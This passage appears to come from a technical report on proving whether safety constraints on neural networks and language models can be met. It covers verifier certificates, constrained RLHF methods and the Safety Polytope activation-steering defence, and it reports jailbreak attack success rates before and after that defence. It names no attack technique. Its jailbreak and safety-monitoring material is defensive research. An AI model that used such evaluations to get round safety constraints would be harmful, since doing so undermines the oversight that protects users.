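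Tao and Thakur tested the method on networks and violated properties from the 2022 VNN-COMP, an annual competition for programs that verify neural networks. The method solved all 423 problems that had a single property, while two baselines that combined earlier editing methods with a verifier solved 185 and 117. When a network had to satisfy all its properties at once, the method solved 62 of 66 problems within an hour each, and the baselines solved 45 and 48. The properties in the four unsolved problems may still be compatible.

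| What the designer may change | What a solution proves | What a failure proves |
|---|---|---|
| The last layer | Those weights work in the ordinary network | No last layer works with the earlier layers frozen |
| One layer of a decoupled network | Those weights work in the decoupled network | No weights in that layer of the value channel work |
| One layer's weights and later biases, with fixed on–off states | Those parameters work in the ordinary network | Nothing about other on–off states |
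| One layer's weights and later biases, with bounds over an input region | Those parameters work for every input in the region | Nothing, because the bounds may be loose |

Later work extends provable repair to other requirements and architectures. In *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks*, Tao and Thakur (2025) constrain a network's gradients, which measure how its output responds to small changes in the input. Their experiments include the language models Llama 3 and Qwen 3. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses bounds over sets of inputs to remove discrimination between individuals. In *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, Nawas, Tao and Thakur guarantee that a transformer classifies a chosen set of images correctly, without changing its architecture.

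### Why linearising can mislead in both directions

When weights in two layers can change, the output depends on their products. If a signal x passes through a weight a and then a weight b, the output is abx, so requiring an output of at least 1 at x = 1 means ab ≥ 1. A common shortcut is to linearise the function by replacing it with its tangent at the current parameters. Constrained training methods do this at every update.

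The values a = b = 1 satisfy the constraint ab ≥ 1. But at a = b = 0, the product ab and both its partial derivatives are zero, so linearising the constraint there gives 0 ≥ 1, which is impossible.

Linearising can also make an impossible constraint look satisfiable. The constraint θ² ≤ −0.1 has no solution, because a square is never negative. The tangent to θ² at θ = 1 is 2θ − 1, so the linearised constraint is 2θ − 1 ≤ −0.1, which any θ up to 0.45 satisfies. A designer could create a constraint like this by requiring a squared error to fall below a level it can't reach.

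If g is convex, a "no" from the linearised constraint is reliable. The tangent to a convex function never lies above it, so if the linearised version of g(θ) ≤ 0 has no solution, neither does the original. A "yes" can still be wrong, as it was for θ², which is convex. The product ab is neither convex nor concave, so neither answer is reliable.

Combined with a bound on its error, the linearisation can prove that no nearby parameters satisfy the constraint. Since (a − b)² ≥ 0, the product ab is at most half of a² + b², which is half the squared distance from the origin. So no parameters less than √2 from the origin satisfy ab ≥ 1. The witness a = b = 1 lies at exactly that distance. A training method that takes only small steps from the origin could correctly report that no such step satisfies the constraint, even though a larger change would.

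### Relaxation and branching

To prove that no parameters work anywhere in a region, a solver can relax the products and then divide the region into smaller pieces. Take these constraints:

ab ≥ 0.6
a + b ≤ 1.2
a and b between 0 and 1

The McCormick relaxation replaces ab with a new unknown p and keeps only linear inequalities that the product satisfies. In the square, (1 − a)b can't be negative, so p ≤ b, and a(1 − b) can't be negative, so p ≤ a. The relaxation also puts two lower limits on p, which don't matter here. The relaxed problem has the solution a = b = p = 0.6, but the real product at that point is only 0.36, so the solution isn't a witness and the question is still open.

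The solver now branches by splitting the square at a = 0.6. The tighter range for a gives tighter limits on p:

| Half | Upper limits on p | Why p can't reach 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| a ≤ 0.6 | p ≤ 0.6b and p ≤ a | It would need b = 1 and a = 0.6, which add up to 1.6 |
| a ≥ 0.6 | p ≤ b and p ≤ a + 0.6b − 0.6 | It would need b ≥ 0.6, so a = b = 0.6, where the second limit is 0.36 |

Both relaxed halves are infeasible. Since the halves cover the whole square, the original constraints have no solution. The certificate consists of the split and one set of multipliers for each half. For the right-hand half, the multipliers are 1 for the limit on a + b, 0.4 for the first limit on p, 1 for the second limit on p, and 1.4 for p ≥ 0.6. Adding the scaled constraints gives the contradiction −0.24 ≥ 0.

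Proving a conflict takes more splits when the constraints miss by only a little. The relaxation overestimates a product by at most a quarter of the rectangle's area. If the designer requires ab ≥ 0.37 when the true maximum is 0.36, the gap is 0.01, and squares with sides shorter than 0.2 are always small enough to prove the conflict. Splitting each parameter's range into six equal pieces is enough, and gives 36 squares. Doing the same for n parameters gives 6ⁿ boxes, which is about 60 million for ten parameters and more than 10⁷⁷ for a hundred. A good solver splits only where the relaxation is loose, so it often needs far fewer boxes, but in the worst case the number still grows exponentially.

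Swapping two hidden units in a layer of a neural network, along with their weights and biases, doesn't change what the network computes. A layer of ten units therefore has 10! = 3,628,800 equivalent arrangements, and a solver may have to rule out each one. The designer can avoid this by requiring the units' biases to be in ascending order, which removes the duplicate arrangements without limiting the functions the network can compute.

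### Polynomial certificates

Some proofs need no branching if the multipliers can be polynomials. For the same constraints, consider the sum

(1.2 − a − b)(1.2 + a + b) + 4(ab − 0.6) + (a − b)²

For any solution, every part of the sum is non-negative. The first is a product of two non-negative factors, the second is four times a constraint, and the third is a square. But expanding the sum cancels all the terms with a or b and leaves −0.96. This is a contradiction, so no solution exists. A reader can check the proof with school algebra.

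Such proofs are called sum-of-squares certificates because their multipliers are usually sums of squared polynomials. They can also prove conflicts that ordinary conic certificates cannot, such as the one between the delivery robot's constraints xy ≥ 1 and y = 0. Multiplying y = 0 by −x and adding xy − 1 ≥ 0 gives the contradiction −1 ≥ 0.

A theorem called the Positivstellensatz guarantees that every finite list of polynomial constraints with no real solution has a certificate of this general type. It applies to ReLU networks too, because y = ReLU(z) is equivalent to y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0. To find a certificate, a solver fixes a maximum degree and solves a semidefinite program. If the solver finds none, one of higher degree may still exist, so the answer is "unknown".

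The main obstacle is the size of the program. For squares of quadratic polynomials, the matrix has one row for each product of at most two parameters, which gives 5,151 rows for 100 parameters and 501,501 for 1,000. Solvers can exploit constraints that each involve only a few parameters, but a dense network layer has little of this structure. The numerical answer also needs the same protection against rounding errors as any other certificate.

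### Solvers that allow a small error

A δ-complete solver can handle activation functions that aren't polynomials, such as tanh. It answers either "unsatisfiable", which means that the exact constraints have no solution, or "δ-satisfiable", which means that the constraints have a solution after each one is loosened by δ. The solver typically reaches its answer by dividing the region into boxes and bounding each function on each box.

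With δ = 0.01, the example's main constraints become ab ≥ 0.59 and a + b ≤ 1.21. These still conflict, so the solver must answer "unsatisfiable". With δ = 0.2, they become ab ≥ 0.4 and a + b ≤ 1.4, and a = b = 0.7 satisfies both. The solver may then answer "δ-satisfiable" even though the exact constraints conflict. A designer should treat this answer as "unknown" until a point is found that satisfies the exact constraints. Reducing δ makes the answer more informative but usually requires the solver to check more boxes.

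### Safe for all inputs, or safe for some parameters

Let N(x; θ) be the network's output for input x and parameters θ, and suppose the designer has written down which outputs are safe for each input. Three questions are possible:

1. **Verification:** with θ fixed, is N(x; θ) safe for every x in a region?
2. **Feasibility at listed inputs:** is there a θ for which N(x; θ) is safe at each of x₁, …, xₘ?
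3. **Feasibility over a region:** is there a θ for which N(x; θ) is safe for every x in the region?

The unknown is the input in the first question and the parameters in the second. One unsafe input is enough to answer the first "no", and one θ that satisfies the constraints is enough to answer the second "yes". In the third question, which combines the first two, substitution is no longer enough to confirm a proposed θ because there are infinitely many inputs to check. A "yes" therefore requires both the parameters and a proof that they pass verification.

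All three are hard in the worst case, even for ReLU networks. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, cites the 2017 result of Katz and colleagues that verifying properties of these networks is NP-complete, even for linear requirements on a bounded region. Strictly, deciding whether an unsafe input exists is NP-complete, and it is in NP because such an input can be checked quickly. Deciding whether all inputs are safe, the complementary problem, is coNP-complete.

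Tao and colleagues cite a result by Goldberger and colleagues (2020) that the second question is NP-hard even if the designer changes only one layer. With k units that can switch on or off and m inputs, there are up to 2ᵏᵐ combinations of on–off states. The third question is at least as hard as verification, because it becomes the verification question when the designer allows only one value of θ.

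Sotoudeh and Thakur report that Goldberger's exact method could repair only three points on the collision-avoidance network after running for a few days. Their decoupled version handled more than 150,000 points in under thirty seconds because it turns the problem into a linear program.

A "no" to the second question also proves a "no" to the third, because if no θ is safe at every input on a short list, no θ is safe over a region that contains those inputs. A designer can alternate between two programs. A solver finds parameters that work for the inputs listed so far, and a verifier looks for an input where those parameters fail and adds it to the list. The answer to the third question is "yes" if the verifier proves that there is no such input, and "no" if an exact solver proves that no parameters work for the list.

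If no parameters are safe at every input, there is usually a finite list of inputs at which no parameters are all safe. Such a list is guaranteed to exist if the parameters lie in a bounded region that includes its boundary and the set of safe parameters for each input also includes its boundary. The list may be very long, because Helly's theorem limits its length only when the constraints are convex.

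### Network verifiers that produce proofs

Verifiers are large programs with their own bugs and rounding errors. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes how one verifier, Marabou, produces evidence that a separate program can check. Marabou looks for an unsafe input, which serves as the evidence if it finds one. If none exists, it produces a tree of cases with a Farkas certificate at the end of each branch.

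Their small example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. The first hidden unit outputs v₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂), the second outputs v₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and the network outputs y = 2v₂ − v₁. Suppose an output between 4 and 5 is unsafe. Since v₂ is at most 1, v₁ is at least 0, and an unsafe y is at least 4, the expression 2v₂ − v₁ − y is at most 2 − 0 − 4 = −2. The output equation requires this expression to equal zero, so a multiplier of 1 on that equation is enough to prove that the unsafe outputs can't occur.

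If outputs of 1.5 or more are unsafe, these bounds are too weak, because they allow y to reach 2. The verifier then splits on the second unit but not the first, because the first unit's input is never negative.

- **The second unit is on.** Then v₂ = x₂ − x₁, so y = x₂ − 4x₁, which is at most 1.
- **The second unit is off.** Then v₂ = 0, so y = −v₁, which is at most 0.

Both cases rule out 1.5. A checker confirms that the arithmetic in each case is correct and that the cases cover every possibility. Full proofs also contain steps that tighten one unit's bounds because another unit's bounds have changed, and the checker needs a rule for each kind of step.

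Marabou's first checker was written in C++ and used floating-point arithmetic, so rounding could still affect the result. Desmartin and colleagues rewrote it in Imandra with exact arithmetic and proved that its core, which applies Farkas' lemma, is correct. They also proved some facts about the tree, including that its splits cover the search space, but left certifying the whole program to future work. In their tests, the new checker was more reliable but less scalable than the first.

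Verifiers that work on large networks often replace the network with a simpler abstraction that allows every behaviour of the original. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) notes that existing proof-producing verifiers don't support this step. A complete proof has to show that the simpler network is safe and that its safety carries over to the original. Existing tools can prove the first part, and Elboher and colleagues propose a method for the second, which they describe as preliminary. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) lists recent advances in verifiers, including tighter relaxations, additional linear constraints called cutting planes, and support for activation functions other than ReLU.

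These proofs treat the inputs as unknown and the weights as fixed. The same approach can prove that no choice of weights for a single layer satisfies the constraints at every input in a given list. This is because, if the other layers are fixed and the on–off states of the units are known, the output is linear in that layer's weights. When weights in several layers can change, the output contains products of those weights, which require the relaxations described earlier.

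### General claims that safety can't be certified

Two recent papers argue that the difficulties go far beyond slow computation. Agarwal claims that no verification procedure can be sound, complete and tractable at once, and gives two theorems. A sound procedure never certifies a misaligned system, a complete one certifies every aligned system, and a tractable one runs in polynomial time.

The first theorem relies on the hardness of verifying ReLU networks and assumes P ≠ NP. For systems that can simulate any computer program, it relies instead on Rice's theorem, which rules out any general method for deciding what programs do. Agarwal notes that deployed language models have fixed context windows and finite precision, so only the hardness result applies to them.

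The second theorem assumes that alignment concerns the full range of inputs, so that for any finite set of inputs, an aligned and a misaligned system can agree on the whole set. A tractable procedure can try only finitely many inputs, so it can't distinguish the two systems. If it is sound, it has to reject both.

This argument holds for a tester who sees only outputs, but Agarwal defines a verification procedure as one that receives the system itself. A procedure that can read the parameters doesn't have to try every input. In Agarwal's example, the system outputs 1 when x is greater than θ, and is aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Reading θ and comparing it with 0.05 gives the correct verdict for every system of this kind. Agarwal says that no verifier could distinguish θ = 0.04 from θ = 0.06 without a query between the two values. Even a tester who sees only outputs needs just one such query,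 at x = 0.05.

Without the second theorem's argument, the claim rests on the first, which does apply to bounded, clearly specified constraints and means that no fast procedure is likely to give the right answer for every network. But it doesn't prevent a verifier from proving that a particular network is safe, and Agarwal lists Marabou among the tools that are sound and complete but can take exponential time. Neither theorem covers requirements about a finite list of inputs or addresses whether safe parameters exist.

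*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes stronger claims, including that safe policies have measure zero, which would mean that random parameters are safe with probability zero. Its four core assumptions are that the systems can fit any pattern on a finite set of inputs, that safety means no input leads to catastrophe, that risk never falls as the error rate rises, and that the error rate society tolerates approaches zero as systems become more capable.

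The paper proves that checking safety is coNP-complete when inputs have m bits and the tolerated error rate is below 2⁻ᵐ. The proof builds a policy that is safe wherever a logical formula is true, so proving the policy safe means proving that the formula is always true. With 20-bit inputs, the threshold is about one in a million. This worst-case result limits general procedures in the same way as Agarwal's first theorem.

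The measure-zero theorem would matter more for feasibility, but its proof fails. According to the proof, if safe parameters have a margin of at least ε, an arbitrarily small change can push the margin below ε. When the margin is strictly greater than ε, this contradicts the continuity of the margin, which the proof also states. Even if there were unsafe parameters arbitrarily close to every safe setting, the safe ones could still fill almost all of the space, just as irrational numbers fill almost all of the number line even though there is a fraction between any two of them.

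A one-weight network is a counterexample to Yao's theorem. If the output is ReLU(wx), inputs lie between 0 and 1, and outputs of 1 or more are catastrophic, every weight below 1 is safe. Every weight below 0.9 remains safe if the inputs can be up to 0.1 larger. Yao's own simulation is also hard to reconcile with the theorem. Of 50,000 random linear policies, 0.372% (about 186) had a hazard probability below 1%. This criterion is looser than the theorem's, but finding that many policies that meet it can't be evidence that the share of safe policies is zero.

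The opposite of the theorem is true for a finite list of strict inequalities on continuous functions of the parameters. If one setting satisfies them all, every setting close enough to it does too, so the set of solutions has positive volume. The set can have zero volume when the designer requires exact equalities, such as a + b = 1, but solutions can still exist and be easy to find. Linear solvers routinely solve such equations.

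Yao also argues that training paths will almost never reach the safe set. This result takes as an axiom that the safe set's dimension is more than one lower than the parameter space's, so it isn't evidence that safe parameters are rare. Yao argues more broadly that designers use machine learning because they can't list all the rules for good behaviour, and so can't list all the rules for safety either. That is a serious objection to treating any list of constraints as complete, but it doesn't affect whether the constraints on a given list can be satisfied together.

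## Language models trained under several constraints

Language models are too large for exact methods that search over parameters. Developers can also rarely write down which responses are safe, so they train other networks to score responses for qualities such as helpfulness or harmlessness, and constrain the average scores. A proof that these constraints conflict is still possible, because it requires only the possible responses and their scores, not the model's parameters.

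Constrained fine-tuning starts from an existing reference model and looks for parameters that

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β × (divergence from the reference model)
subject to: the average of gⱼ(x, y) is at least bⱼ, for every j

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's response, r is the main learned reward, and each gⱼ is another score with a threshold bⱼ. The divergence is the KL divergence, and β sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model. A designer can also put a fixed limit on the divergence.

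### A certificate from the best responses

Suppose for now that the model can be any rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over a finite set of responses. An average score is a weighted sum of these probabilities, so each threshold is a linear constraint. A limit on the divergence is a convex constraint. As with policies in a known environment, if no such rule satisfies all the constraints, then no setting of the network's parameters does either.

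For example, suppose an assistant receives two prompts equally often, and these are the only possible responses:

| Prompt | Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to remove a stain | Full answer | 1 | 1 |
| How to remove a stain | Refusal | 0 | 1 |
| How to make a toxic gas | Full answer | 1 | 0 |
| How to make a toxic gas | General safety advice | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| How to make a toxic gas | Refusal | 0 | 1 |

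The designer wants an average helpfulness of at least 0.8 and an average harmlessness of at least 0.9, which total 1.7. Subtracting 1.7 from the sum of a response's two scores gives at most 2 − 1.7 = 0.3 for the stain and 1.3 − 1.7 = −0.4 for the gas. These maximums average −0.05, but a model that met both thresholds would average at least zero. The thresholds therefore conflict, and the multipliers (1, 1) are the certificate.

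In general, the thresholds conflict exactly when some multipliers λⱼ ≥ 0 satisfy

average over prompts of [ maximum over responses of Σ λⱼ(gⱼ(x, y) − bⱼ) ] < 0

Such multipliers prove a conflict because no model can achieve a higher weighted sum than one that always gives the response with the highest weighted sum for each prompt. They exist whenever there is a conflict. With finitely many prompts and responses, the lists of average scores that models can achieve form a bounded polytope. If none of these lists meets every threshold, a hyperplane strictly separates the polytope from the lists that do. Lists that meet every threshold can contain arbitrarily high scores, so none of the hyperplane's multipliers can be negative. This is the argument used for the one-state fetching task, applied to each prompt separately.

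The certificate depends on the mix of prompts. If 60% of the prompts were about stains, a model could just meet both thresholds, but only by giving the full answer to one in six requests about toxic gas. To rule this out, a designer needs a separate harmlessness threshold for dangerous prompts.

### What a closeness limit changes

The penalty β affects which model is best, but it can't make compatible thresholds conflict if the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability. A fixed limit on the divergence can make them conflict. Suppose the reference model gives the only safe response to a prompt a probability of 1%. Raising this to 50% takes a divergence of about 1.6, so a limit of 1 is incompatible with a requirement to respond safely at least half the time.

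With a limit δ > 0 on the average divergence, the certificate needs one more multiplier, μ > 0, and the condition becomes

μδ + μ × average over prompts of ln E[exp(Σ λⱼ(gⱼ(x, y) − bⱼ)/μ)] < 0

where E is the average over the reference model's responses. The logarithm acts as a softened maximum, in which a high-scoring response counts for less if the reference model rarely gives it. By a standard formula, the average weighted sum for any model, minus μ times its divergence, is at most the second term. A model that met all the constraints would therefore make the whole expression at least zero. In the 1% example, λ = 1 and μ = 0.2 give about −0.12, which proves the conflict. Such multipliers exist for every conflict because the reference model has zero divergence, so the closeness limit meets the Slater condition.

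### Why samples can't supply the maximum

The certificate is easy to check for a table of five responses, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens. The scores also come from neural networks, so finding the best response is a hard search problem for every prompt.

Developers usually sample some responses and keep the best one. This gives a lower bound on the maximum, but the certificate needs an upper bound. Suppose there were a reply to the gas question that scored 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.95 for harmlessness, perhaps one that explained which cleaning products to keep apart. This reply could meet both thresholds, but a designer whose samples had missed it would wrongly report a conflict. An upper bound based only on the range of the scores is valid but too weak to prove a conflict. If no score can exceed 1, the weighted sum is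 at most 0.3 for each prompt.

With a closeness limit, the designer needs an average over the reference model's responses, which is easier to estimate. But rare responses with very high scores can dominate this average, and a small sample usually misses them. The logarithm of a sample average is also too low on average, so this error tends to make compatible constraints look incompatible.

Samples are better at proving feasibility than infeasibility. If some mixture of the sampled responses meets every threshold, then a feasible response distribution exists for those prompts, though a network may not be able to produce it.

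### Computing the multipliers before training

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, find the multipliers first and then train the language model once. They collect responses from the reference model, score them, and minimise the function

D(λ) = β × average over prompts of ln E[exp((r + Σ λⱼhⱼ)/β)]

where hⱼ is the amount by which a response's score exceeds the required average. They then fine-tune the model on the combined reward r + Σ λⱼgⱼ. This avoids repeatedly updating the model and the multipliers together, which is expensive and often unstable.

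Huang and colleagues assume strict feasibility, meaning that some response distribution exceeds every threshold. If the thresholds conflict, D has no minimum. Increasing the multipliers in the direction of a certificate lowers D without limit, because for large multipliers the logarithm behaves like the maximum over responses. A designer could therefore use the calculation to test feasibility, but only for mixtures of the sampled responses.

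Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter reproduction of Alpaca under a single safety constraint. They used 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts to compute multipliers for eight thresholds, which ranged from 1.4 points below the reference model's average safety score to 5.4 points above it. The calculation predicted the trained models' safety scores well, and the models nearly met the thresholds. But a model that falls slightly short of a threshold doesn't prove that the threshold can be met, and experiments with one constraint can't show how the method handles conflicts between several.

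The computed multipliers tended to be too large with fewer than about 100 sampled responses per prompt, especially for strict thresholds. Small samples may miss the rare, very safe responses that make a strict threshold achievable, which would explain the overestimates.

### From response distributions to network parameters

A response distribution that meets the thresholds is useful only if the network's parameters can be set to approximate it. In *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) bound the approximation error with a parametrisation gap ν. For every response distribution, some parameter setting must produce a distribution that differs from it by at most ν on every prompt, both in the sum of the absolute differences between probabilities and in the divergence from the reference model.

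If the network can closely approximate any distribution, it can meet thresholds that some distribution exceeds by a large enough margin. When every constraint score lies between −M and M, changing the probabilities by ν in total changes an average score by at most Mν. With M = 20 and ν = 0.01, this is 0.2, so the network can meet the thresholds if some distribution exceeds all of them by at least 0.2. If no distribution meets the thresholds, the network cannot meet them either. If the best distribution exceeds them by only 0.1, this bound does not settle whether the network can meet them.

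The paper's main results assume that some parameters satisfy every constraint with a margin greater than Mν. They also assume that some distribution strictly satisfies every constraint, and that this remains true for some slightly altered thresholds. Under these and some technical conditions, the trained model's average scores differ from those of the best distribution by at most an amount proportional to √ν, so the model may still violate the constraints slightly. Zhang, Li and colleagues argue that ν should be small because sufficiently large networks can approximate any distribution, but this argument does not determine ν for a particular model.

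Their method, CAID, alternates between fine-tuning the model and updating the multipliers, using 600 prompts and 64 responses per prompt for each update. On the same Alpaca model, with required safety improvements of 3 to 9 points, CAID came closer to the thresholds than the one-shot method, which tended to fall short of low thresholds and overshoot high ones.

A second experiment used a version of LLaMA2-7B with thresholds for both harmlessness and humour. For 14 pairs of thresholds, the trained models generally came close to the required improvements. The cost in helpfulness rose as the thresholds became stricter:

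| Required harmlessness gain | Required humour gain | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | +1.11 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | +0.78 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | +0.28 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.02 |

The last row might suggest, but doesn't prove, that a designer can't require gains of 1 in both scores and 0.5 in helpfulness. The closeness penalty discouraged larger changes to the model, and training may not have found the best parameters.

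### What growing multipliers show

As in other constrained training, CAID's multipliers grow without limit if the thresholds conflict and every fine-tuning step is exact. But growth over a finite run doesn't prove that the thresholds conflict.

For example, the multipliers may need to be large. If some distribution exceeds every threshold by ζ, the sum of the optimal multipliers is at most the greatest possible loss in the objective divided by ζ. If that loss is 10, the bound is 20 when ζ is 0.5 and 200 when ζ is 0.05. If each update adds 0.05, reaching 20 takes 400 updates, so a designer who stops after 100 would only see the multipliers grow. The multipliers can also keep rising because the samples are small or because the network can't represent the distributions that meet the thresholds.

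The designer can still use the multipliers to look for a certificate. Dividing each multiplier by their sum gives weights that show which thresholds are hardest to meet together, and these weights are natural candidates for λ. They prove a conflict only if the designer also finds an upper bound on the best weighted score for each prompt, and the average of these bounds is negative.

Multipliers that level off are more informative. Each update adds at least the step size times the shortfall, so the average shortfall over a run is at most the multiplier's total rise divided by the product of the step size and the number of updates. If a multiplier rises by 20 over 1,000 updates with a step size of 0.1, the average shortfall is at most 0.2. If it rises by the same amount over 10,000 updates, the average is at most 0.02. A system that chose one of the saved models at random for each prompt would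 have the same average shortfall. However, no single saved model need come as close to the threshold, because the average is over the models' responses, not their parameters.

### A penalty that presupposes a feasible model

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, avoid changing multipliers altogether. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training a model on learned rewards.) Their method maximises

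average reward − k × max(average cost − d, 0)

where the cost measures harmfulness, d is its limit, and k is a fixed penalty weight. The penalty applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit. The abstract describes this as "guaranteeing feasibility", but the theorem behind the claim is narrower.

The theorem compares the best model under the penalty with the best model that respects the limit. According to the theorem, if rewards lie between −R and R and k is at least R/ε, the first model has at least as high a reward as the second and exceeds the limit by no more than ε. The proof sets the second model's penalty to zero, which is valid only if that model respects the limit. Pandit and colleagues don't list feasibility as an assumption, but the theorem presupposes it by referring to an optimal solution of the constrained problem.

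The penalised problem can still have an optimal solution when no model meets the limit. If the lowest possible average cost is 0.3 and the limit is 0.1, the best model under the penalty exceeds the limit by at least 0.2, however large k is. Training would still return a model, and nothing in the objective would indicate that the limit cannot be met.

The proof also relies on an unstated assumption that the safe model's average reward is non-negative. For example, if R = 1, ε = 0.1 and k = 10, a safe model with a reward of −1 and a cost exactly at the limit scores −1. A model with a reward of 1 that exceeds the limit by 0.15 scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which is higher even though the violation is greater than ε. Doubling the required weight to 2R/ε fixes the proof.

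Pandit and colleagues choose a moderate k by experiment and don't use R. In one test, they set k to 30. If rewards could reach 10, the corrected theorem would then allow the average cost to exceed the limit by up to 0.67, on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem also applies to the best possible model rather than the one that training finds. It limits only the average cost, so individual responses may have much higher costs.

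The paper has a related result for choosing among several sampled responses, and this time it states the condition explicitly. If at least one response is within the cost limit and the penalty weight is large enough, the chosen response exceeds the limit by at most ε. This proof needs the same correction for negative rewards.

On 120 unseen jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving harmful answers, the trained model gave 106 safe responses, compared with 22 for the earlier Safe-RLHF model. The new method's own cost model judged the responses, so these counts aren't independent evidence. Human judges also compared the two models on 1,172 prompts, and the new one had a 59% win rate for harmlessness, counting ties as half a win. These results support the training method, but to show that a particular cost limit is feasible, a designer would have to measure a model's average cost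 and find it within that limit.

### Linear constraints on a model's activations

*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) again uses linear constraints, but applies them to the model's activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next while the model processes a text. The method, called the Safety Polytope, leaves the model's weights unchanged. A small added network, the concept encoder, turns the activations into a feature vector f. The text counts as safe if f satisfies φₖ·f ≤ ξₖ for every facet k of the polytope.

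Training derives the facets from texts labelled safe or unsafe. It adds a penalty for each facet that a safe text violates or satisfies by less than a set margin. It assigns each unsafe text to one facet and adds a penalty unless the text violates that facet by at least the margin. It also favours feature vectors with few large entries, which helps individual facets specialise. For instance, one facet responded most strongly to kidnapping and another to bullying, although the labels didn't name these categories.

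When the model generates text, the method looks for the smallest change to the activations that satisfies all the facets, and then continues from the new activations. Chen and colleagues solve this problem only approximately, with a few optimisation steps. Averaged over nine kinds of attack, the success rate fell sharply for two of three models:

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after |
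|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.92% | 0.26% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.77% | 3.25% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.57% | 11.81% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, hardly changed. However, Ministral often gave incoherent responses under attack, and Chen and colleagues offer no formal safety guarantee.

The main text describes no check that the learned polytope is non-empty, but one of the comparison methods provides indirect evidence that it is. This method refuses every request whose features lie outside the polytope, so it would have refused everything if the polytope were empty. Instead, it kept MMLU accuracy close to the original for Llama2 and Qwen2. A direct check would also be easy, since a single labelled text whose features satisfy all the facets would prove that the polytope is non-empty.

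Finding activations that satisfy every facet shows less than finding weights that satisfy every constraint. The steering problem allows any activations, so activations copied from one safe text satisfy the facets for every prompt, but the model might then write something unrelated to the question. A non-empty polytope also doesn't show that any weights would keep the activations inside it without steering. If the facets conflicted, no activations would be safe by this encoder's definition, but a retrained model might represent the same requirements differently.

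### Conflicts between written rules

Developers also state requirements in prose, as in OpenAI's model spec, and these can conflict before anyone turns them into scores. In the stress test by Zhang and colleagues, at least two of the three AI checkers flagged all five OpenAI models' responses in 9.7% of the scenarios where those models disagreed most and 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. When a flag from any one checker was enough, the first figure rose to 49.4%, so the apparent rate of conflict depends heavily on how one combines the verdicts.

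Even if all five models fail to comply with the spec, its principles don't necessarily conflict. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, all five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The researchers see a tension between factual accuracy and the spec's principle that no topic is off limits. But they also point to an example in the spec where the model should write a business plan for a tobacco company without raising moral concerns. If that example applies to the essay, a compliant response exists and the models failed to give it.

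In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) examine the text of the spec instead of the models' behaviour. They point out that models may disagree because of their training even when the rules are consistent, and may all resolve a real conflict the same way. Their system, VeriSpec, splits the spec into 405 rules, each with a condition and the behaviour required when that condition holds. It groups related rules that have the same level of authority, because the spec already determines which rule takes precedence when the levels differ. A language model then looks for a situation in which two rules apply and no response can satisfy both. It must also explain why the spec's examples and exceptions don't resolve the conflict.

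VeriSpec reported 13 conflicts, and Xie and colleagues confirmed five by hand. OpenAI's spec developers responded positively and began internal discussions. The system is useful for finding passages to review, but the other eight reports are unconfirmed, and a report that no response can satisfy both rules is not a proof. Its definition of a conflict also covers only pairs of rules, so it excludes cases like the warehouse robot's, where the original requirements conflict only when all three are combined.

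Even a real conflict in one situation needn't make average thresholds incompatible, because good scores on other prompts can compensate.

One confirmed case comes close to having a certificate. A user asks the model to add comments to code that contains a syntax error and return only the code. One rule forbids changing anything the user didn't ask the model to change, and another requires working code. A computer ignores comments when it runs a program, so adding them can't fix the error, and the rules conflict if read strictly. But the second rule is that code should "typically" be executable. If this request is an exception, the model can leave the error in place and follow both rules.

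## Constraints that are estimated, sampled or learned

A certificate for Aw ≥ c proves that the constraints conflict as written, but the numbers in A and c are often measured. For example, the 2 in the warehouse robot's care requirement (b > 2t) might come from a few timed runs in which rushing gained an average of two extra tasks. Whether the conflict is real then depends on how far off the numbers could be.

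### When a certificate survives errors

Let y be a certificate for the estimated constraints, so y ≥ 0, yᵀA = 0 and yᵀc > 0. Suppose the true coefficients are A + E and the true thresholds are c + e. Any w that satisfies the true constraints also satisfies their weighted sum:

yᵀ(A + E)w ≥ yᵀ(c + e)

Because yᵀA = 0, the left-hand side is just (yᵀE)·w. If ‖w‖ ≤ R, this is at most R‖yᵀE‖*, where the dual norm ‖v‖* is the largest value of v·w over all w with ‖w‖ ≤ 1. The certificate therefore still rules out every w of size up to R if

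R‖yᵀE‖* + |yᵀe| < yᵀc

The designer knows only limits on the errors, so the inequality has to hold for the worst errors within those limits.

With margins of 1, the robot's three original requirements are b − 2t ≥ 1, 2s − 3b ≥ 1 and 3t − s ≥ 1, and the multipliers (3, 1, 2) give yᵀc = 6. If the absolute values of the weights add up to at most R, the dual norm is the largest absolute entry. If every coefficient, including the zeros, is within η of its true value, no entry of yᵀE can exceed (3 + 1 + 2)η = 6η in absolute value. With exact thresholds, the certificate therefore remains valid if 6Rη < 6, or η < 1/R. For R = 20, it holds for coefficient errors below 0.05.

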